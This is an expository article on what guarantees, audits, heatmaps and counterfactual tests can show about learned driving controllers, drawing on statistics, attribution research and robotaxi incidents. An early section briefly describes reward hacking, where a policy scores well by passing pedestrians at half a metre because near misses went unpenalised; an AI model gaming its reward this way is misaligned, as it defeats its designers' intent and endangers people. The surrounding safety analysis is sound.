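# Auditing and debugging learned controllers in safety-critical use: what interpretability can and cannot guarantee

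## Learned controllers, and what guaranteeing, auditing and debugging them mean

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what it does next. In an automated car or a warehouse robot, it takes in camera images, other sensor readings and perhaps an instruction in words, and outputs a steering angle, a braking force or a set of joint movements, usually many times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand, as equations and rules that another engineer could read. Many current robots and vehicles use learned controllers, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, set by a training procedure. Nobody can tell from reading the parameters why the machine brakes for one pedestrian but not for another.

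*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the known weaknesses of learned controllers. They are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and small adversarial changes to the input can make them fail. The survey attributes these problems to the same growth in complexity that made the robots useful, so improving the controllers' performance will probably not solve them.

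### Policies and how engineers train them

Researchers call a controller a policy, meaning a function from what the machine senses to what it does next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the standard mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function $R$ that scores each action in each state. For a car, the state includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby, and $p$ covers how the brakes respond and what pedestrians do. The car has only sensor readings of the true state, and nobody knows $p$ exactly.

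Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, in which people drive a car, or steer a robot arm by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and their actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its output at each recorded moment is close to what the person did. The policy learns what people did, but nothing directly about why. If drivers in the recordings mostly braked at crossings when the car ahead was also braking, brake lights predict braking about as well as pedestrians do, and nothing in the training favours the pedestrian as the cue.

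Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its parameters to favour actions that led to a higher total reward over the run. Its weakness is that the reward can omit things the designer cares about. If a designer rewarded progress along the route and penalised collisions but not near misses, a policy that passed pedestrians at half a metre would score very well. Researchers call this reward hacking.

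Many newer systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take in images and language and output actions, sometimes with written reasoning about the scene. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on a very large collection of images and text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of robot or driving recordings. They often do this by imitation, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. The earlier training can give the model general knowledge, such as that a child may follow a ball into the street, as well as associations that nobody on the driving team chose.

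Whatever the training method, a driving policy runs in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Open-loop testing, which compares single outputs with recorded data, leaves out this feedback. Suppose a car brakes slightly late for a crossing. It is now closer to the pedestrian, and moving faster, than any careful driver in the demonstrations was. The next camera image is unlike the training images, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes the car even further from the situations in its training data.

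A rough calculation gives an idea of how fast this can grow. Say that a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it never gets back to familiar ground and errs at every later step. Over $T$ steps, a test on recorded data would turn up about $\varepsilon T$ errors. In the closed loop, a first mistake at step $t$ costs $T - t + 1$ errors, and adding these up over all the steps gives at most

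$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\, T(T+1)/2.$$

For a ten-second approach with ten decisions a second ($T = 100$) and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors is 0.1 on recorded data and up to about 5 on the road. The argument goes back to Ross and Bagnell, whose 2010 work Manganaris and colleagues cite on poor generalisation. The upper figure is a worst case, and real policies often recover, particularly if the demonstrations include recoveries from bad positions. Reinforcement learning suffers less because the policy trains on situations that its own actions produced, at least in the simulator. Still, a good score on recorded data is fairly weak evidence of how well a policy will drive on the road.

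### One crossing, three demands

A car approaches a crossing at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Someone who wants the car's controller to be "safe" or "explainable" might be asking for a guarantee, an audit or help with debugging, and each needs different evidence.

A guarantee is a statement that holds for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. For example, a guarantee might be that the car stops before the crossing for every approach speed up to 30 miles an hour and every pedestrian who steps out while the car is at least 25 metres away. This assumes that the road allows braking at 6 metres per second squared and that the sensors register the pedestrian within half a second. Stopping in time is physically possible, since at 30 miles an hour the car covers 6.7 metres in the half-second and needs another $v^2/2a \approx 15$ metres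 to stop, about 22 in all. Someone would still have to prove that the learned policy brakes early and hard enough in every one of those cases. Formal verification attempts this by either confirming a property for all possible runs of a model or producing a counterexample. The guarantee does not apply on an icy road or when the cameras register the pedestrian late, even if the car happens to stop.

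An audit gathers evidence on a specific question about a controller's behaviour. An auditor might ask whether a self-driving car yields as reliably to people in dark clothing at night as it does by day, and run several hundred matched approaches on a test track or in a simulator. The answer comes with a sample size and a margin of error, but it can still be very useful because a regulator can act on a gap between night and day without knowing the cause. An auditor can also search deliberately for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. This is a good way to find bugs, but finding none does not guarantee that the controller has none.

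Debugging begins with a failure, such as the car not yielding to a pedestrian one evening. The engineers look for the cause (perhaps low sun, or a parked van that hid the pedestrian until late), change the system, and check that the change worked. Even a convincing diagnosis can fail that check. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports that Waymo took corrective action after incidents on freeways in May 2026, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that its cars kept entering active construction zones.

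Success at one of these tasks is of limited help with the others. For example, a proof about a controller's behavior on dry roads does not explain its failure on a wet one, and fixing a failure caused by low sun does not show how many other causes of failure there are.

### Why driving and counting is slow

The obvious way to test a car's safety is to drive it and count the failures. Suppose the auditor stages 300 approaches to the crossing and the car yields every time. How high could the true failure rate still be?

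Let $p$ be the probability of failure on each approach, and let the approaches be independent. The probability of $n$ approaches without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run this long would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 approaches without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, which would be far too high for a car that passes dozens of crossings a day. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. The approximation is already close at 30, giving 10% where the exact formula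 gives 9.5%.

Deaths on the road are far rarer than failures in surgery, so the same arithmetic calls for far more trials. In NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the US road-safety regulator estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Treat each mile as a trial and turn the rule around:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.10 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 273 \text{ million miles}.$$

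A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national one. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest half-year rate, for January to June 2026, as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate would raise the distance to about 294 million miles, though the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the rate for that full year.

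Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for the research organisation RAND with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive some 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT's AgeLab whom Sataua interviewed, thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Demonstrating a death rate ten times lower than the human one would take ten times the distance, about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

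Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. That mileage alone does not show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The formula applies only to miles without a death, and a single death raises the multiplier from 3.0 to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 431 million miles. The national rate also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, while Waymo's safety analysis covers five metropolitan areas.

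Measuring more common outcomes takes much less driving. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Researchers could therefore measure injuries years before they could say much about deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews work by Kusano and colleagues, who found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than the human benchmark after 7.1 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for people. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. This is good evidence that the cars crash less often overall.

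The driving record is weaker evidence about any particular situation, partly because the derivation assumes that the miles are independent. Sataua reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt, but six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three human drivers would have decided more or less separately, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same closure. A million miles from one fleet therefore probably provide less evidence than a million independent miles. Reimer adds that remote staff help the cars, so the record reflects the whole service and not just the policy, and that the software kept changing as the miles accumulated.

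### What an explanation can add

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone and will need other methods. This makes explanations attractive. If engineers knew that the car stopped because of the pedestrian, they would have some grounds to expect it to stop for the next pedestrian, without staging another 300 approaches.

The inference works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the action. An explanation can easily be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. Suppose the car stops at the crossing and its display reads "stopping for pedestrian". Any passenger would accept that, but the policy may have responded to the brake lights of the car ahead, in which case it may well drive on when the pedestrian is there and the other car is not. To find out, someone has to intervene,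 for example by removing the pedestrian from the scene and running the policy again, because the explanation alone cannot show what caused the stop. The result can still mislead. If the pedestrian and the brake lights were each enough to make the car stop, it will stop with either one removed, although both played a part. An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone understand the action, as with a complete printout of the network's arithmetic.

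Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they describe. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, sorts explanations by whether they cover a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. "It braked here because of the pedestrian" explains a single action. A policy-level explanation, such as "It brakes whenever something person-shaped is within 20 metres of its path", is much more useful to an auditor, but it also claims much more, and a single counterexample can disprove it.

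Engineers can build a controller that people can read, such as a short list of rules, or they can train an opaque one and explain it afterwards. A readable controller is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful at least as far as the rules go (a rule that mentions "pedestrian" still depends on whatever detects pedestrians). An explanation made afterwards is separate from the controller, so someone has to check that the two match. This distinction is easy to miss with surrogates, which are simple models, often decision trees, that researchers train to copy a network's behaviour. A tree that drives the car in place of the network is the controller, but if the network still drives, the tree is a description of it that may be wrong.

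Several kinds of explanation are in use. Heatmaps score how much each part of the input mattered to an output. Counterfactual tests change one thing in the scene, the text or the network and record whether the action changes. Stated reasoning is the text that some VLAs produce about the scene and the intended manoeuvre, before or alongside the action. Studies of internal activity examine, and sometimes edit, a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Readable policies replace the network with a decision tree or a short program.

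Other tools check a controller without necessarily explaining it. Proofs show that the controller satisfies a written property for every input in a set. Shields block or replace actions that appear unsafe according to a model of the world. Runtime monitors raise an alarm when failure seems likely. After a real crash, investigators reconstruct what happened from whatever records the vehicle and the company kept.

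Let $X$ be the set of cases that matter, such as all the approaches to the crossing described above, and let $\varphi(x)$ mean that the car behaves acceptably in case $x$. A guarantee is the claim that $\varphi(x)$ holds for every $x$ in $X$. A heatmap or a stated reason concerns a single case, and an audit usually concerns a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Extending a result from the sample to all of $X$ requires a further assumption. The rule of three assumes that future cases come independently from the same source as the tested ones, and even then it gives only an upper bound on the failure rate and cannot prove that there are no failures. For any of these methods, one needs to know which cases its result covers, on what assumptions, and, where it offers a reason for an action, whether anybody has tested that the reason is the real one.

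## Heatmaps of the inputs that matter to a decision

Heatmaps usually use colours over the camera image to show how much each part of the input mattered. Engineers can make them for almost any network without retraining it, which probably explains much of the technique's popularity. If the car at the crossing stops and the brightest patch lies on the pedestrian, the heatmap may not show that the car stopped for the pedestrian, though most people would conclude that it did. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on which calculation produced the colours.

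### Three ways to compute the scores

Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, such as the braking force, for an input image $x$ with pixels $x_i$. A gradient map scores each pixel by the slope of the output:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A pixel's slope is how fast the braking would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all the pixels at once.

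A perturbation map hides a region $R$, for example by blurring it, and runs the network again:

$$s_R = \lVert f(x_{\setminus R}) - f(x) \rVert,$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with the region hidden. If the output is a planned path, the bars stand for the distance between the two paths. This takes one run of the network per region, so it is slower.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$, often an all-black image, and adds up the slopes on the way from there to the real image:

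$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so each pixel receives a share of the output.

Consider a toy controller with only two inputs, the visibility $p$ of the pedestrian and the brightness $b$ of the brake lights ahead, each between 0 and 1. It brakes at $f = 6\min(1,\, p + b/2)$ metres per second squared. At dusk, with $p = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, it brakes at 4.8. In daylight, with $p = b = 1$, it brakes at its maximum of 6. With zero as the baseline, the scores are:

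| Method | Dusk: pedestrian | Dusk: brake lights | Daylight: pedestrian | Daylight: brake lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding one input | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 2 |

At dusk the methods roughly agree. In daylight the gradient map is blank, because at full braking a tiny change in either input has no effect. Hiding the brake lights doesn't change the braking either, although they would account for all the remaining braking if the pedestrian were absent. Integrated gradients nevertheless attributes a third of the braking to the lights. None of these results is wrong, but an engineer could conclude from them either that the controller relies on brake lights or that it doesn't.

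Another problem with hiding part of an image is that a blurred or blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the patch itself. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) measures how much the choice of patch matters for policies that play Atari video games. The test starts from a completely hidden screen and restores the pixels in order of their heat, so a good heatmap should restore the policy's output quickly. On Pacman, heatmaps made with black patches scored 3.08 (higher is better) when the hidden screen was black, against 0.53 for random heatmaps. When the hidden screen consisted of random pixels, the same heatmaps scored 0.54, which was worse than the 0.85 for random ones. Heatmaps made with grey patches showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.98 on random pixels and 0.32 on black.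 A black patch effectively deletes what it covers in Pacman because the game's background is black, but no single colour would do the same in a street scene.

### Testing what people read into heatmaps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how reinforcement learning researchers used heatmaps. From 11 of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims based on heatmaps of Atari-playing agents. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3 claims. They checked two by changing something on the screen, and for the third they produced more heatmaps from more runs of the game. Some claims were hard to test at all, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

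Atrey and her co-authors then tested three such interpretations using Toybox, a version of the games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They made gradient, blur and object-masking heatmaps of each altered scene.

The best-known interpretation of these heatmaps comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often clear a vertical tunnel through the wall and send the ball up behind it. Heatmaps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, they should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested this by reflecting the bricks from left to right, both with and without reflecting the ball and paddle. The highlighting did not carry over in either case. When they moved the bricks sideways in small steps, the tunnel became brighter on the heatmap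 towards the right and dimmer towards the left. The original highlighting therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

The test rules out the general claim that people had drawn from the heatmap, but it doesn't show what the agent had learned. The agent may aim at tunnels only on the side where its own play usually makes them, or the heatmap may be a poor indicator of aiming. For a car, the general claim is usually the important one. An auditor wants to know that the car responds to pedestrians who step out from either kerb.

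The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the on-screen score was often as bright on the heatmap as the player's figure. The experimenters froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, with 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each change. The agent's reward differed under each change, often because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the heatmaps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in heat ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one correlation was statistically significant. The heatmaps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which was surprising, but they showed almost nothing about how the agent used it or when this would cause trouble.

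In the third test, on the same game, the researchers thought enemies became brighter as they approached the player, but the data mostly did not support this. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and heat, but in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, no correlation exceeded 0.07 in either direction.

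Atrey and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are tools for exploration, not explanation. Their experiments used one training method, two games and small networks by present standards, so they cannot show how often heatmaps mislead on a modern driving model. The conclusion still seems right. Without a heatmap, for example, an engineer might never have thought to check whether the score in Amidar mattered to the agent's decisions, and it took an experiment to find out.

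### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed an easier check that doesn't require control over the scene. It replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if the new heatmap looks much like the original, the original cannot be showing what the network learned. It may only be tracing edges and other prominent features of the image.

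When Huber ran this check on perturbation heatmaps for Atari policies, most methods passed. The main exception was the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues, which Atrey and colleagues had also used. It barely changed when Huber randomised the network's output layer, which turns the earlier layers' output into a choice of action. This happened because the map's formula adds up the changes in all the actions' scores, and so registers any general disturbance. Measuring only how much the chosen action's score changed largely fixed the problem.

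Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, applied a variant of the check to policies that plan delivery routes. Afifi altered the data for the customer with the highest attribution score and counted how often the policy's next choice changed. With trained weights, it changed in 47 to 49% of cases. With random weights, it changed in 12 to 14% for two designs based on graph networks but 27% for a simpler design, which suggests that part of the simpler design's attribution came from its architecture rather than from training.

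Passing the check is necessary, but it is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. In Afifi's study, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored within two percentage points of each other at finding a customer whose alteration changed the decision, yet they explained the same policies differently. For the simpler design, gradients assigned about 60% of the weight to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to delivery time windows, making them the leading factor. The faithfulness score does not help in choosing between these two explanations.

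The attributions also varied between copies of the same policy. Afifi trained each design four times from different random starting points, and the copies' attributions agreed on the most important customer only about half the time. They agreed on the most important broad type of constraint more often, in 63 to 99% of cases. If driving policies behave similarly, a heatmap made before retraining may be out of date afterwards, even if the car drives just as well.

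### What attribution scores cannot tell you

The checks so far are experiments on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit for integrated gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods. SHAP scores an input by averaging its contribution over the different orders of adding the inputs to a baseline.

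Both methods have two properties that users often cite as advantages. They are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone.

Together, these properties can give the same score to two controllers that respond in opposite ways as a pedestrian gets closer. Let $x$ be the apparent size of the pedestrian, with 0 for no pedestrian and 1 for the present scene, and let $f(x)$ be the braking. Controller A brakes at $4x$. Controller B brakes harder as the pedestrian grows, reaches 5 at $x = 0.8$, and then eases off, passing through 4 at $x = 1$. Completeness gives the pedestrian a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 4$ for both controllers, but as the pedestrian comes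 closer still, A brakes harder and B brakes less. The score misses this difference because it depends only on the braking at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and not on the slope at $x = 1$, which is what matters for safety here.

The proof generalises this trick by bending the function outside a small window around the present input. This can produce a model with any chosen behaviour inside the window and any chosen score. Linearity allows the construction to work with many inputs, because each input can have its own curve.

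Now suppose a user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with this input or that it falls. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every decision rule based on the score alone,

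$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes something outside the window, which is nearly always true of a black image. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, as the family of ordinary neural networks is. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the usual attribution methods recover exactly. It also does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and the same paper proves that gradients are perfectly reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes. Perturbation maps are generally exempt too, since their scores need not add up to a particular total.

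It is also a worst-case result, which shows that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. To test whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, and someone studying a street scene cares about whole pedestrians, so I would not apply the image result directly to driving.

 

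Running the network directly avoids the problem. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ runs at random values within a distance $\delta$ of the present one detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, a 5% range and a 1% effect, five runs give a 92% chance of detection for one input. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for ten of them Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs. This is affordable for a few well-chosen questions about a scene, but not for every combination of pixels.

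### Heatmaps as a warning of planning errors

A heatmap that doesn't explain a decision could still be useful if its overall pattern differs between good and bad decisions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three published driving models that plan a path using images from six cameras. Their study is probably the best evidence so far that heatmaps can be useful in driving.

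They divided the images into small patches and searched for those that mattered most to the planned path. Keeping only these patches should leave the path almost unchanged, and removing them should change it a lot. They then reduced each heatmap to three numbers: how evenly the heat spread over all the pixels, how widely it spread within each camera's image, and how unequally it was divided among the cameras. They reasoned that a plan is fragile if it depends on one small patch or one camera.

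The test used recorded drives from the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The three numbers together had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. They were better at predicting collisions, meaning planned paths that overlapped an obstacle in the recording. A randomly chosen colliding plan received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The results held up when Yang and colleagues fitted the score on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest.

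This could help an auditor with limited time. On unseen scenes, reviewing the 10% of plans with the highest risk scores would find 40 to 42% of the plans with the worst displacement errors, about four times as many as a random selection. Reviewing 20% would find 61 to 64% but still miss more than a third of the worst plans, so a low risk score is not a reason to trust a plan.

Much simpler information sometimes predicted error better than the heatmaps did. For UniAD, the car's current speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with displacement error, against 0.30 for the three heatmap numbers. The heatmaps did add something, since combining them with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48. Speed was also nearly useless for predicting UniAD's collisions. The most informative number differed between models. Overall spread was the best single predictor of error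 for BridgeAD but almost useless for GenAD, so engineers would have to fit the score separately for each model, and perhaps again after a large update.

The method is also far too slow to use on the road. One heatmap took about 3 minutes for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD. All the tests were open-loop, so they do not show whether the risky plans would have led to crashes. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a safety certificate.

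### Whether heatmaps help people judge a controller

Most heatmaps are made for people to look at, so they can also be tested by measuring what people learn from them. Huber and his co-authors did this with 133 participants recruited online and three Pacman agents. One agent had trained on the normal game score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short videos of the agents, then judged which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy and which agent in each pair was the better player.

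Half the participants in the experiment saw videos of ordinary moments of play, and the other half saw important and varied moments chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS. Within each half, some people's videos also had a green heatmap over the picture, which made four groups of 33 or 34 people.

Which moments of the agent's behaviour participants saw mattered much more than whether heatmaps were added. With ordinary moments, participants chose the better agent 54% of the time without heatmaps and 65% with them, a difference just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.062$). With well-chosen moments, the figures were 70% and 71%. Heatmaps did not help participants identify important objects with either kind of moment. With ordinary moments, the average score was lower with heatmaps (0.73 against 1.5), but the study tested only for improvements, so it cannot show whether the drop was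 real. With well-chosen moments, the score rose to about 2.5 with or without heatmaps.

Heatmaps may have helped a little with one task, describing the agents' strategies. Among participants who saw the well-chosen moments, those who also had heatmaps scored 2.13 for accuracy, against 1.50 for those without ($p = 0.088$). Huber notes that an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, which used still images, found a similar difference ($p = 0.086$). A study with groups of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a small benefit remains quite possible.

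Part of the difficulty was that people did not know how to read the heatmaps. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was better when its heat covered a wide area, because it seemed to be considering more information. Huber attributed the spread to the agent not yet having learned what was important. Yang and colleagues start from an intuition similar to the pilot participants', that relying on a narrow part of the scene is risky. Either interpretation can be right for a particular controller, and the heatmap alone does not show which. Participants with a background in AI seemed to benefit more from heatmaps when choosing between agents, but only 17 of them did that task. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether heatmaps help engineers debug a car, since it mostly tested laypeople watching Pacman.

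A second experiment, with 159 participants in the analysis, replaced the heatmaps with an explanation built into the agent. These agents learned a separate prediction of future reward for each source of points, such as pills or ghosts, and participants saw the predictions as a bar chart. The charts improved people's ability to rank the agents' priorities ($p < 0.001$). The comparison with heatmaps is not entirely fair, since the bars showed almost exactly what participants were asked to identify, and they appeared beside still images instead of video. Even so, when one agent's two main priorities were nearly equal, only 31% of participants who saw both the charts and well-chosen moments identified the stronger one.

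These agents had different goals, but none was faulty. Huber also describes a study by Olson and colleagues that used a deliberately flawed Space Invaders agent, which could not see one type of object. Computer-generated images showed participants how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently, and helped them tell the faulty agent from a normal one. The object that the faulty agent could not see stayed the same from image to image while the others changed, which made the fault fairly easy to notice.

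## Changing the scene to see whether the plan changes

Editing the scene and rerunning the policy is an especially useful test for controllers trained by imitation, because they can learn to respond to something that merely accompanied the cause of the driver's action.

### How imitation picks up the wrong cue

Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the second is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the driver closely on recorded data, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

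A rough calculation shows why the problem is hard to see in the recordings. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds. The brake light is already on in 29 of the 30 braking frames, so a policy that copies the light misses only the first one, when the driver reacted to the pedestrian. On the road, this policy never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

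More recordings of the same kind may not help. With ten times as many stops, copying the light still gives the right answer in 29 of 30 braking frames, and it does just as well on the held-out recordings used to check for overfitting. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V that compared two driving policies, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That path shows what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next. The policy given the path predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a lot of variation between runs).

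Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute this diagnosis and blame feedback, in which the policy comes to rely on a cue that its own actions change once it is driving. They found no confounding in the strict statistical sense, because the policy in de Haan's experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert. Plain imitation would then learn the right policy if it had unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the expert. These conditions look hard to meet on the road, since careful drivers seldom get into the situations that a policy most needs to learn to escape. Both groups agree that more data does not solve the problem when the expert responded to something missing from the recordings.

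Sometimes the system's design creates the shortcut. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that learns from a human operator's takeovers how to correct a large robot model. If the model proposes action $a_b$ and the operator does $a_h$, the network's training target is $a_h - a_b$. A network that also receives $a_b$ as an input can cancel that term exactly. Guo and colleagues proved that its task is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, regardless of the amount of data. With enough takeovers the network would presumably learn the whole task anyway, but a robot on site has only a few hours of them, so they withheld $a_b$ from the network.

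Experimenters can separate cues that appear together in recordings by intervening on one at a time. For example, they can switch the dashboard light on with an empty road ahead, then put a pedestrian in front of the car with the light off. Whichever change makes the policy brake is a cause of its braking, however closely the two cues were correlated in training. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the same method to test a model's written reasons.

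### The Check-Up, step by step

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Check-Up, probably the most thorough test of this kind on driving policies, to six released policies: three conventional planning networks (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three vision-language-action models, or VLAs (SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5). The researchers took recorded frames with a pedestrian close to the car's path and ran every policy on three versions of each frame.

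The first version is the original. In the second, software outlines the pedestrian, removes them and fills the gap with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses a laser scanner, the researchers also deleted the laser points on the pedestrian. The third version keeps the pedestrian but makes the image look like night by darkening it, draining the colour and adding a blue tint and noise.

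A separate object detector then checked the edits. It found the pedestrian in all of the original images, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and in 89.9% of the night-style ones. So removal usually worked, and the darkened pedestrian was usually still visible, at least to this detector.

Call the three planned paths $X^O$ (original), $X^R$ (removed) and $X^N$ (night). Each gives the car's position every tenth of a second for 2.5 seconds, which makes 26 points. The two main measurements are average distances between the original plan and each of the others. For the removed pedestrian,

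$$F = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{t} \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t \rVert,$$

and for the night-style image,

$$I = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{t} \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t \rVert.$$

$F$ is how far the plan moves because of the pedestrian, and $I$ is how far it moves because of the lighting. The calculation is the same as for displacement error, except that it compares two plans from the same policy instead of a plan and a human's path.

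Since $F$ has no direction, the researchers also measured $\Delta S$, how much farther from the pedestrian the policy plans to stay, on average, when it sees them. They computed each plan's average clearance from where the pedestrian actually walked, allowing 1.4 metres for the bodies of the car and the person, and subtracted the clearance of $X^R$ from that of $X^O$. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if $F$ and $\Delta S$ were both at least half a metre and, where a night plan existed, $F$ was larger than $I$.

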